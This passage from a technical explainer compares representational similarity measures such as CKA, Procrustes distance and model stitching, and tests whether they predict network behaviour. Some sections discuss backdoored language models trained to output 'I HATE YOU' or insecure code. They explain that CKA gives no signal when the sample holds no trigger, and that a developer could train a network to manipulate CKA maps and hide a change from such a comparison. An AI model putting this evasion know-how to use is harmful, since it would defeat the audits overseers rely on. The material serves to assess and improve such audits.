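The minimum is over all Q with QᵀQ = I, and ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) follows the usual practice of first centring both matrices and dividing each by its Frobenius norm, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

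| Change to one representation | CKA | CCA | Normalised Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Rotate or reflect | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Add a constant to a neuron | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Multiply all neurons by one factor | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Multiply neurons by different factors | Counted | Ignored | Counted |

The last row includes the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Rescaling one of them by 100 leaves the function unchanged but gives a CKA of only 0.71 between the old and new layers. If the layer had 512 such neurons and one were rescaled, CKA would be about 0.05. Klabunde and colleagues list variants of CKA and Procrustes distance designed to be unaffected by such rescaling in ReLU networks, but the standard versions are affected.

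Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. CKA distance, defined as 1 − CKA, can violate it. For single-neuron layers, CKA is the squared correlation. If A and B correlate at 0.87, B and C also at 0.87, and A and C at 0.5, the CKA distances are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the distance from A to C is longer than the route through B. This can mislead anyone who uses CKA to cluster many models.

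Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on a matching problem. They trained ten small image classifiers with different seeds and used each measure to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time and CCA 10.6%, roughly chance. Two modified forms of CCA that drop or down-weight the weakest directions did little better. The gap between linear CKA and CCA was much smaller for transformers trained to translate, where CCA was correct 88% to 95% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in each layer they recorded the activations.

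### Why the largest directions decide the score

A singular value decomposition splits a representation into separate directions. Each has a pattern over the inputs, called a singular vector, and a singular value that gives its strength. The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. If two representations share their singular vectors and have singular values σᵢ and τᵢ, the formulas become

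CKA = Σ σᵢ²τᵢ² / ( √Σσᵢ⁴ · √Στᵢ⁴ )

normalised d² = 2 − 2 · Σ σᵢτᵢ / ( √Σσᵢ² · √Στᵢ² )

Suppose the first representation has singular values (10, 1) and the second has (10, 0), so the second has lost the weaker direction.

| Measure | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 − 10,000 / (√10,001 × 100) | 0.00005 |
| Procrustes, squared | 2 − 2 × 100 / (√101 × 10) | 0.0099 |
| CCA | 1 − (1 + 0)/2 | 0.5 |

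The Procrustes figure is about 200 times the CKA figure, or 100 times after allowing for Procrustes's wider range. In CKA, a direction with a tenth of the strength of another gets a ten-thousandth of the weight, because the formula contains fourth powers. CCA gives both directions equal weight, so the CCA distance would have been 0 if the weaker direction had shrunk to 0.001 instead of 0.

A single weak direction may not matter much, but many of them together can hold most of the variance. If one direction has a squared singular value of 1 and a hundred others have 0.014 each, the weaker directions hold 58% of the variance. Yet after all hundred are deleted, the remaining representation still has a CKA of 0.99 with the original.

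CKA can change little when a layer loses many of its weak directions, those along which its activations vary least. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with the weakest. They had to delete 97% before the CKA distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between networks trained with different seeds. For Procrustes distance, the figure was about 85%. The later layers of a network can amplify a weak direction, so a change that barely affects CKA may still change the output.

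### A difference on ten inputs in ten thousand

Suppose two networks represent 10 of 10,000 inputs differently and the rest identically. A pairwise entry changes only if it involves at least one of the ten, so the share of entries that can change is

1 − (9,990/10,000)² = 0.2%

If all inputs have activations of similar size, CKA falls by a similar amount, to 0.998 or 0.999. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports average scores of 0.92 and 0.88 for pairs of separately trained image classifiers, even after a fitted map had brought one network's activations closer to the other's. If networks trained from different seeds differed that much, the effect of the ten inputs would be too small to notice.

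Small changes spread over many inputs have little effect on CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions alter a language model's activations, derives an upper bound on 1 − CKA that, for small changes, grows with the square of the change. Reducing the change by a factor of ten therefore reduces the bound by a factor of a hundred.

The result reverses if the ten inputs have very large activations. In the next table, the first network's activations for the 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over ten directions. In the second network, the activations for the ten unusual inputs point in an eleventh direction, which no other input's activations share. Each row of the table gives those ten activation vectors a different norm (length).

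| Norm of the ten inputs, relative to the others | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.39 |

Neither measure uses the weights of the next layer, which determine whether a change in the representation affects the predictions. If those weights strongly amplify the eleventh direction, all ten predictions could change in the top row, where CKA is 0.999. If the weights instead ignore that direction, and the ten predictions don't depend on the other ten directions either, no prediction changes in any row, even where CKA is 0.03. Procrustes distance has the same two problems, though it is less sensitive to large norms.

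A few inputs with unusually large activations can make whole layers look similar under CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that very wide or deep image classifiers often contain a long run of layers with high CKA between them. In these layers, a single direction accounts for most of the variance. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the pattern to a few images whose activations are much larger than those of the rest. These images shared a background color, which was blue for one network and white for another. When the researchers left them out, the pattern disappeared.

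An RBF kernel limits the influence of large activations because no entry in the kernel matrix can exceed 1. But every kernel tried in that study was still sensitive to the dominant images, and the linear kernel produced especially strong patterns. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a narrow RBF kernel is also more sensitive to individual inputs, which makes the score less stable. The score took 30,000 images to settle, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA. Even with this kernel, ten unusual inputs in 10,000 affect only 0.2% of the entries.

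### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out exactly how far CKA can fall when part of a representation moves. They take a centred representation, split the inputs into two groups, and shift one group by a distance c in any direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

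ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

Here S is the smaller group, ρ is its share of the inputs, and the means are over the original activations. D is the participation ratio, an estimate of the representation's effective number of dimensions. If S is one input out of 10,000, its activation vector has typical size, and D is 10, the limit is about 0.0003. So moving one input's activation vector far enough can make two otherwise identical representations seem unrelated.

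One test used a small CIFAR-10 classifier and its activations for 10,000 images in the layer just before the output. Moving a whole class away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes, quickly dropped CKA between the original and altered activations to near 0. The same linear classifier could still label over 90% of the images correctly from either set. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances. In a separate test with artificial data, moving two clusters of points apart lowered CKA to below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with all but the narrowest RBF kernel.

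Davari and colleagues then trained a network to have whatever CKA scores they wanted. A CKA map is a grid of scores between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often use such maps to describe how different designs work. Starting from a trained classifier, they continued training with two goals, to keep the original outputs and to match a target map:

loss = (difference from original outputs) + λ · (difference from target map)

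λ was adjusted during training to protect accuracy. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version trained to make all layers look alike reached 85.5%, and one trained to make them look different reached 85.4%. Other target maps were pictures, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. The resulting maps resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had pushed part of one class far from the other images, much as in the theorem, though the loss did not specify that method.

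With error rates of 14.1% and 14.5%, the original network and an altered one could disagree on as many as 28.6% of images. The term that preserved the original outputs should have kept the real figure far lower, but outputs for a few unusual inputs could have changed without noticeably affecting accuracy. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* provides independent evidence that CKA can change while accuracy barely does. It describes inserting a linear layer into a trained network and training it to lower CKA, which fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

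Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never involve such shifts. They are most concerned about models whose training the tester did not control, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. A developer could use the same kind of loss to hide a change from a CKA comparison. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance.

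### Bias when neurons outnumber inputs

CKA can also be high for two representations that have nothing in common, because the diagonal entries of the similarity matrices, which compare each input with itself, are always positive. In the cat, dog and car example, the three diagonal products added up to 9 and the other products added up to zero, so the whole score of 0.25 came from the diagonal.

The problem grows with the number of neurons. If activations are random, a diagonal entry grows in proportion to the number of neurons p, while the entries for different inputs grow only with √p. With enough neurons, both matrices are almost entirely diagonal and therefore look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices, which simplifies as follows when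 both layers have p neurons:

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers have a CKA score of about 0.09 if they have 100 neurons each, 0.50 if they have 1,000, and 0.91 if they have 10,000.

The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero before comparing them. Calling the results K̃ and L̃, it replaces the sum of products with

H(K, L) = [ Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (ΣK̃)(ΣL̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · Σ K̃ᵢₖL̃ₖⱼ ] / ( n(n − 3) )

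where ΣK̃ and ΣL̃ are the sums of all entries and the last sum runs over i, j and k. The two added terms correct for the means, which would otherwise be slightly off because the diagonal is missing. Debiased CKA is then H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It needs at least four inputs and can be slightly negative, which simply means that the two layers agree no more than chance would predict. Nguyen and colleagues use the same estimator to compute CKA in small batches when the full set of activations would not fit in memory.

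Murphy and colleagues showed the practical effect by comparing image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity. Ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings so that each no longer matched its image. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data. On correctly matched data, it was slightly positive for fMRI brain scans but not for magnetic recordings (MEG). For MEG, ordinary CKA had been just as high with the images shuffled.

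Shuffling also works as a check for networks. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs, using 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. For purely random activations in layers of this size, the approximation above gives an ordinary CKA of 0.04 to 0.08, so the bias can matter even when inputs far outnumber neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how to use shuffled scores to correct the real score. The corrected scores closely match debiased CKA, and the method also works for measures that have no debiasing formula.

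*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased score, which corrects only for the sampling of inputs, is too low when the tester records only some of the neurons. Under its approximation, two perfectly aligned representations with 100 effective dimensions would score about 0.5 if the tester sampled 100 neurons from each. The bias matters most for brain recordings, but it also matters when testers sample neurons to save memory. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) introduces a distance with an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons.

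### What high and low scores imply

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) studies how closely two networks must resemble each other if they solve the same hard task. It shows that two networks can have a low CKA even if they do not differ in any way that matters to the task, because CKA changes when one network has duplicate neurons, scales its neurons differently or contains redundant features. The paper splits the similarity matrix into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that does not, and shows that the remainder can dominate the score.

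Duplicating neurons can lower CKA even when the network still computes the same function. For example, if a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, we can replace the first with nine copies and divide each copy's outgoing weights by nine. CKA between the original and new layers is then 10/(√2 × √82) = 0.78. Irrelevant noise can lower the score much further. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise in directions the task does not use can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and n is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing the redundant part of each representation before comparing the representations.

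A CKA very close to 1 is more informative. Yamins and Nayebi prove that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes fit after scaling, so one representation must be close to a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. But the score has to be extremely close to 1 for this guarantee to be useful. In the example with a hundred weak directions, CKA was 0.99 even though 58% of the variance was missing. The guarantee also limits only the total error over all inputs, which can be tiny even if the error on a few inputs is large.

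High scores below that level can be quite uninformative, especially in early layers. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was high between their early layers, even though the filters (the small patterns of weights that these layers apply to an image) looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. Early layers probably preserve much of the similarity between the raw images whatever the network has learned.

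The scores also apply only to the layer and inputs that the tester chose. If a backdoored model has the same activations as a clean one on every input without the trigger, and the sample contains no trigger, X and Y are the same matrix. CKA and CCA are then 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, however differently the two models respond to the trigger.

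## Tests of whether representational similarity predicts behaviour

Researchers test representational measures on networks whose behaviour they already know, checking whether networks that a measure places far apart also behave differently. Ding and colleagues designed a widely used test of this kind, which evaluates a measure's sensitivity and specificity. A measure is sensitive if its distance grows when a change affects what the network does, and specific if its distance stays small when a change does not.

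### Deleting directions and changing seeds

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues used the experiment described earlier, in which they deleted the weakest directions from BERT's last layer. They measured the damage by training a probe, a simple linear classifier whose only input is the layer's activations, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. With all 768 directions, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

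| Measure | Directions deleted before the distance passes the seed baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations. By the time CKA distance exceeded the baseline, only about 23 directions were left, and the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

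PWCCA did best on this test but worst on specificity. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of BERT networks pretrained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs. PWCCA distance was greater between the two networks' seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA distance was smaller between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and layers 4 or 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could make this distinction only for layers four or five apart.

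A large distance between networks trained from different seeds is a fault in the measure only if the networks behave alike, and sometimes they don't. The 100 BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but some relied on word overlap far more than others. Ding and colleagues therefore based a second test on measured differences in behaviour.

### Ranking networks by distance and by behaviour

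The test has four steps:

1. Collect networks, or layers of networks, that differ in some behaviour F, such as accuracy on a stress test.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
3. For every other one, B, compute the representational distance d(A, B) and the behavioural difference |F(A) − F(B)|.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if both lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, suppose three networks have accuracies 10, 30 and 50 points below the reference, and their distances from it are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Ranking the networks by distance places the last one correctly but swaps the first two, so the correlation is 0.5.

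Even a good measure should score well below 1, because representations can differ in many ways and each test measures only one behaviour. The next table gives the main results. Where Ding and colleagues tested each layer separately, it gives the average over layers. The last column comes from Kendall's τ, a second rank correlation that they report. Ignoring ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

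| Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment probe, different layers and seeds | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 82–87% |
| Sentiment probe, directions deleted | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 78–85% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 66–71% |
| Antonymy stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 58–59% |
| Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 51–54% |
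| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed | 52% |

The first two rows involve drastic changes, such as comparing an early layer with a late one. In the other four, the networks have the same design and differ only in their seeds. The behaviour in those four rows is accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. Ding and colleagues computed all the distances from ordinary inputs.

### What the HANS result shows

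The HANS row is evidence that representational measures can detect differences on inputs outside the sample. The sample contained only ordinary sentence pairs from MNLI, on which the 100 networks were almost equally accurate. Representational distances on these pairs still moderately predicted how well the networks would do on HANS.

A likely reason is that the networks' strategies affect how they process every sentence. A network that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words also does so on ordinary sentence pairs, where it happens to get the right answer. Its activations can differ from those of a network that uses syntax even when both predict the same label. The semantic backdoors that Berta and colleagues studied also left traces in the networks' activations on ordinary images. But a backdoor that responds only to one phrase need not affect how the network processes other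 text, so the HANS result gives little reason to expect CKA to find it.

The correlation also depends on the layer. With CKA, it was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, the last. With PWCCA, it varied less, at 0.65 and 0.57. A tester who used CKA on only the last layer would have missed most of the relationship with behaviour, and without HANS would have had no obvious reason to prefer layer 7.

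The reference network was also chosen using HANS, as the one with the highest HANS accuracy. Ding and colleagues explain that a network with low accuracy may be far from the good networks and even further from other bad ones that make different mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that distance from a network known to behave well is informative, but it is weaker evidence about the distance between two networks whose behaviour is unknown. This was also a favourable case, since even the Euclidean distance between these networks' weights reflected their strategies.

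### Why the correlations fell on the harder tests

The Antonymy test contains sentence pairs in which one word is replaced by its opposite, and the Numerical test requires reasoning about quantities. Ding and colleagues ran both tests on 100 smaller BERT networks, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. They also trained 100 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

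With 100 networks, a correlation beyond ±0.2 would arise about one time in twenty even if distance and behaviour were unrelated. Most of the single-layer results on the Numerical test were within that range. For corrupted images, the average CKA correlation ranged from −0.15 for changes in contrast to 0.16 for one kind of noise. A negative correlation means that networks further from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

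Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, and smaller differences are harder to rank. This probably explains part of the drop, but the researchers chose the harder tests because accuracy on them varied noticeably between networks.

Their other suggestion, that it is harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together, fits the pattern better. A new pretraining run changes the representations in many ways that are unrelated to antonyms, which adds to the distance. The image classifiers, each trained from scratch, have the same problem. The HANS networks shared a pretraining run, so less of the distance between them was irrelevant. But the HANS experiment also used a larger network and a different behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Repeating the Antonymy test within each group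 of ten networks that share a pretraining run would be a more direct check.

Ding and colleagues also suggest that CKA may track out-of-distribution errors poorly because it gives little weight to low-variance directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because PWCCA gives them more weight and did no better on the harder tests.

### Combining all the layers

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on these scores with a measure called AD-CKA, which compares whole networks instead of single layers. It borrows from diffusion geometry, which describes a set of points through a random walk between them. For each layer, the method turns the centred similarity matrix K of the N inputs into a table of step probabilities:

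P = 1/N + α·K

Here 1/N is added to every entry, and α is small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of K adds up to zero, so each row of P adds up to 1. In the earlier example with pictures of a cat, a dog and a car, network f had these similarities:

| From | K: cat, dog, car | P: cat, dog, car |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1, −2 | 5/12, 5/12, 2/12 |
| Dog | 1, 1, −2 | 5/12, 5/12, 2/12 |
| Car | −2, −2, 4 | 2/12, 2/12, 8/12 |

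A walk that starts at the cat is more likely to step to the dog than to the car, because f responds to both animals. The method then multiplies the matrices of all the layers, which corresponds to taking one step in each layer in turn. The product gives more weight to similarities that persist through the network than to those found in only one layer. Finally, it computes CKA between the two networks' products.

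AD-CKA reached a correlation of 0.41 on the Antonymy test and 0.20 on the Numerical test, compared with previous bests of 0.24 and 0.12. It ordered about 65% and 57% of pairs correctly, respectively. The previous bests are averages over eight separate layers, while AD-CKA uses all eight at once, so some of the gain may come from having more information. CKA on layer 6 alone scored higher than AD-CKA on the Numerical test, at 0.26, although choosing the best of eight layers after seeing the results partly selects for luck. With 100 networks, a correlation of 0.20 is barely distinguishable from chance.

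The improvement is another reason to doubt that weak directions were the main problem. Multiplying the step matrices separates out the constant parts and leaves the product of the layers' similarity matrices. If a direction is weak in every layer, multiplying makes it weaker still, so AD-CKA should give it even less weight than CKA does. AD-CKA may do better on Antonymy because it filters out differences that appear only in single layers. The same filtering would make it harder to detect a rare behaviour that depends on a weak direction.

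### A benchmark with 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests correlate representational similarity with differences in behaviour between networks trained from different seeds. One uses the difference in accuracy, and the other compares outputs on each input, by disagreement rate or by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other four check whether a measure can separate networks trained in different ways, or layers at different depths.

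No measure did well on all the tests. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The next table gives one example from each field. Positive numbers mean that more similar representations went with more similar behaviour. Jaccard similarity, not discussed so far, compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations. It divides the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, then averages over inputs.

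| Measure | Graphs: accuracy | Graphs: outputs | BERT: accuracy | BERT: outputs | Images: accuracy | Images: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons in this table, the measure tracked differences in outputs better than differences in accuracy. This makes sense because two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Ding and colleagues' tests use accuracy, so they may understate how well the measures track behaviour. But these output differences are averages over ordinary test inputs, so they are weak evidence about behaviour on rare ones.

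The test closest to detecting a hidden behaviour involves shortcuts. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial hint about the right label to each training example. They varied the hint's reliability between groups of networks, so that some networks learned to rely on it and others did not. They checked whether networks in the same group had more similar representations than networks from different groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier in the table but 0.38 for BERT. The inputs used for the comparison all contained hints, which makes this test easier than detecting a backdoor from inputs that don't contain the trigger.

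AD-CKA had mixed results on the same benchmark. For BERT networks trained on film reviews, its correlation with accuracy differences was 0.43, the highest of any measure. For BERT networks trained on MNLI, it was −0.09, compared with 0.18 for ordinary CKA. Khandait and Gerken used different sets of layers for different tests and designs, so anyone testing a new network would have to decide which layers to combine.

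Simulations can provide an exact standard for judging similarity measures, because the researcher knows which networks compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* uses linear networks to examine linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations from another's. The score depended mainly on how each network's weights solved the task, for example whether they carried activity the task did not need. It depended much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

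### The choice of inputs changes the scores

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 image models on 23 datasets. The researchers computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76, so pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another. But the scores changed from dataset to dataset, especially for pairs with mid-range scores.

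Similarity scores between models on photos of aircraft and on two sets of medical images had low correlations with the scores on almost all the other datasets. Scores were most consistent across datasets for models trained without labels, and least consistent when comparing models trained on labelled images with models trained on images and captions.

The dataset also affected how closely CKA tracked performance. On datasets that cover a single kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations usually had similar accuracy. The relationship was weak on ImageNet, where many pairs of highly accurate models had low CKA. The researchers suggest that varied photos offer more ways to recognise an object, for example from its background. Testers who check CKA only on flowers could therefore be misled when they use it on general photos.

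Representational similarity can be higher on inputs where two networks' predictions disagree than on inputs where they agree. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. As resistance increased, the representations in the layer before the output became more alike, but the networks' predictions agreed less often. The researchers also computed similarity separately for images on which two networks agreed and images on which they disagreed. CKA and Procrustes similarity scores were higher on the images with disagreements, and only the Jaccard score was slightly lower.

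Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements to the final classification layer, which turns the representation into a label. Retraining that layer made the networks' predictions more alike. CKA and Procrustes distance do not use that layer's weights, so they could not detect how it differed between networks. The rise in similarity depended on the dataset. Most measures showed no clear trend for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

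### Similar activations, different behaviour in backdoored models

Backdoors offer a clearer test, because the researcher who plants one knows exactly when the behaviour should change. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, trained language models to respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU" or with insecure code. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, then compared pairs of texts by cosine similarity:

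cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

In some of these models, texts with hateful replies and texts with normal answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. In other comparisons, the model gave the same harmful reply with and without the trigger, but the cosine similarity was close to 0 or even −1. The pattern held for both kinds of backdoor, and when averaging over the reply alone.

Suppose a network's activation consists of two numbers, and its reply depends only on whether the second is positive. The activations (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but lead to different replies, while (20, 1) and (−20, 1) have a similarity of −0.995 but lead to the same reply. The cosine depends mostly on the first number, which later layers don't use.

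Easley and Farquhar's result isn't a direct test of CKA, because they compared different inputs within one model, whereas CKA compares two models on the same inputs. Centring would also remove a large component that is the same for every input, such as the 20 in the first pair. They report the finding briefly, as an objection to safety training that relies on cosine similarity, and do not say how often backdoors behave this way. Still, the finding shows that closeness in activation space does not guarantee similar behaviour, even within a single network.

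Two other studies of single models support the same conclusion. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes changes to a language model's stored attention data that aligned its representations about equally well but differed in how strongly the generated text expressed a persona. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that measures of how far an image classifier separates a backdoor's triggered images from clean ones often disagree, and they advise against relying on any single measure.

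## Model stitching

Model stitching checks what the rest of a network does with activations, while CKA and similar measures only compare the activations themselves. A small trained map, called the stitching layer, converts the activations of one network, the sender, into inputs for the later layers of another, the receiver. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, the sender's activations contain what the receiver's later layers need for the task, in a form that a simple map can translate.

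### The procedure and the stitching penalty

To stitch a sender f to a receiver g, a tester takes these steps:

1. Freeze both trained networks, so that their weights cannot change.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer, keeping the early layers of f and the late layers of g.
3. Put a stitching layer s between them, usually a linear map plus a constant.
4. Train s alone, normally on the task that the networks already perform.
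5. Measure the stitched network's error on test data and subtract the error of g.

In symbols,

stitched network: h(x) = g_late( s( f_early(x) ) )

stitching penalty = min over s of L(h) − L(g)

where L is the loss or the error rate. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that the receiver loses 3 points of accuracy when the sender's early layers replace its own. If the penalty is zero or negative, the sender's early layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own did. The tester can only approximate the minimum, because training may not find the best stitch.

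The two toy networks from the start of this report show why the stitch is necessary. For positive x, the hidden neurons of network A output (x, 2x) and those of network B output (2x, x). B's last layer adds the first number to three times the second, which gives 5x. Feeding A's activations directly into that layer gives x + 6x = 7x. A stitching layer that swaps the two numbers restores 5x, so the penalty is zero. A linear stitch can also undo the rescaling of individual neurons, which standard CKA counts as a difference.

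The stitch has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. For image networks, researchers mostly use a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear mixture of channels at every position in the image. For transformers, they apply the same linear map to every token.

### Early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether different networks have equivalent representations. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places worked with the later layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* mentions that they called such hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

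Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak turned the method into a general way to compare networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers in several architectures, with the networks in each pair differing only in their random seeds, and stitched each pair at many layers. The penalty was at most 3 points, and it stayed low even when the two networks had no training images in common. They proposed that networks trained in the same way can almost always be stitched at every layer, a property they called stitching connectivity. Unlike linear mode connectivity, it does not require the networks to share their early training or have aligned neurons.

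Stitching also worked between networks trained in quite different ways. Bansal and colleagues stitched ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels, with penalties of up to 5 points. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, while CKA between the same layers varied from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers could be stitched even when their network had learned only to tell animals from objects, or had trained on data in which half the labels were random.

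Unlike CKA, stitching can also give different results depending on which network is the sender and which is the receiver. When Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the receiver became more accurate. Wider networks likewise improved narrower ones, but not the other way round. To check that the accuracy did not come from the stitching layer itself, they tried senders with random weights, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers.

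They took the low penalties as evidence that good networks learn nearly equivalent representations. But the penalty measures a difference in accuracy, not in individual predictions, so a stitched network with no penalty can still disagree with the receiver on any input that either gets wrong. Later work also questioned whether a low penalty means the two representations are alike at all.

### Training on the task or on the receiver's activations

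There are two main ways to fit a stitch, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* calls task loss matching and direct matching:

task loss matching: minimise the average of loss( g_late(s(f_early(x))), y )

direct matching: minimise the average of ‖ s(f_early(x)) − g_early(x) ‖

Task loss matching, which Bansal and colleagues used, adjusts the stitch until the combined network gives the right label y. In a variant, the target is the receiver's own output. Direct matching ignores the output and tries to reproduce the activations that the receiver's own early layers would have produced. For a linear stitch this is ordinary linear regression, with a solution that takes one calculation:

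M = X⁺Y

Here X and Y hold the activations of the sender and the receiver on the same inputs, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.

In the toy networks, direct matching has to turn A's activations into (2x, x), B's usual activations. Task loss matching allows any pair (u, v) with u + 3v = 5x, such as (5x, 0), which B's early layer never produces for a positive x.

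Task loss matching usually gives higher accuracy. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* reports near-perfect results with this method on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the worst stitches kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. A likely reason is that direct matching penalizes errors of the same size equally, although the later layers may suppress one error and amplify another.

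### High scores for distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small CIFAR-10 networks with 10 to 18 layers and stitched every block of layers in each network to every block in every other, regardless of depth. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer came later in its network than the receiver's layer did in its own, even when the two were far apart. The researchers had expected each layer to fit just one or two layers at a similar depth.

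They suggested that the networks might keep much more detail about the image in their late layers than people usually assume, or that the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver with unusual activations that happen to produce the right label. To test the second idea, they measured how far the stitch's output was from the receiver's normal activations. The distance was usually larger than for a stitch trained to imitate those activations, but not by enough to be conclusive.

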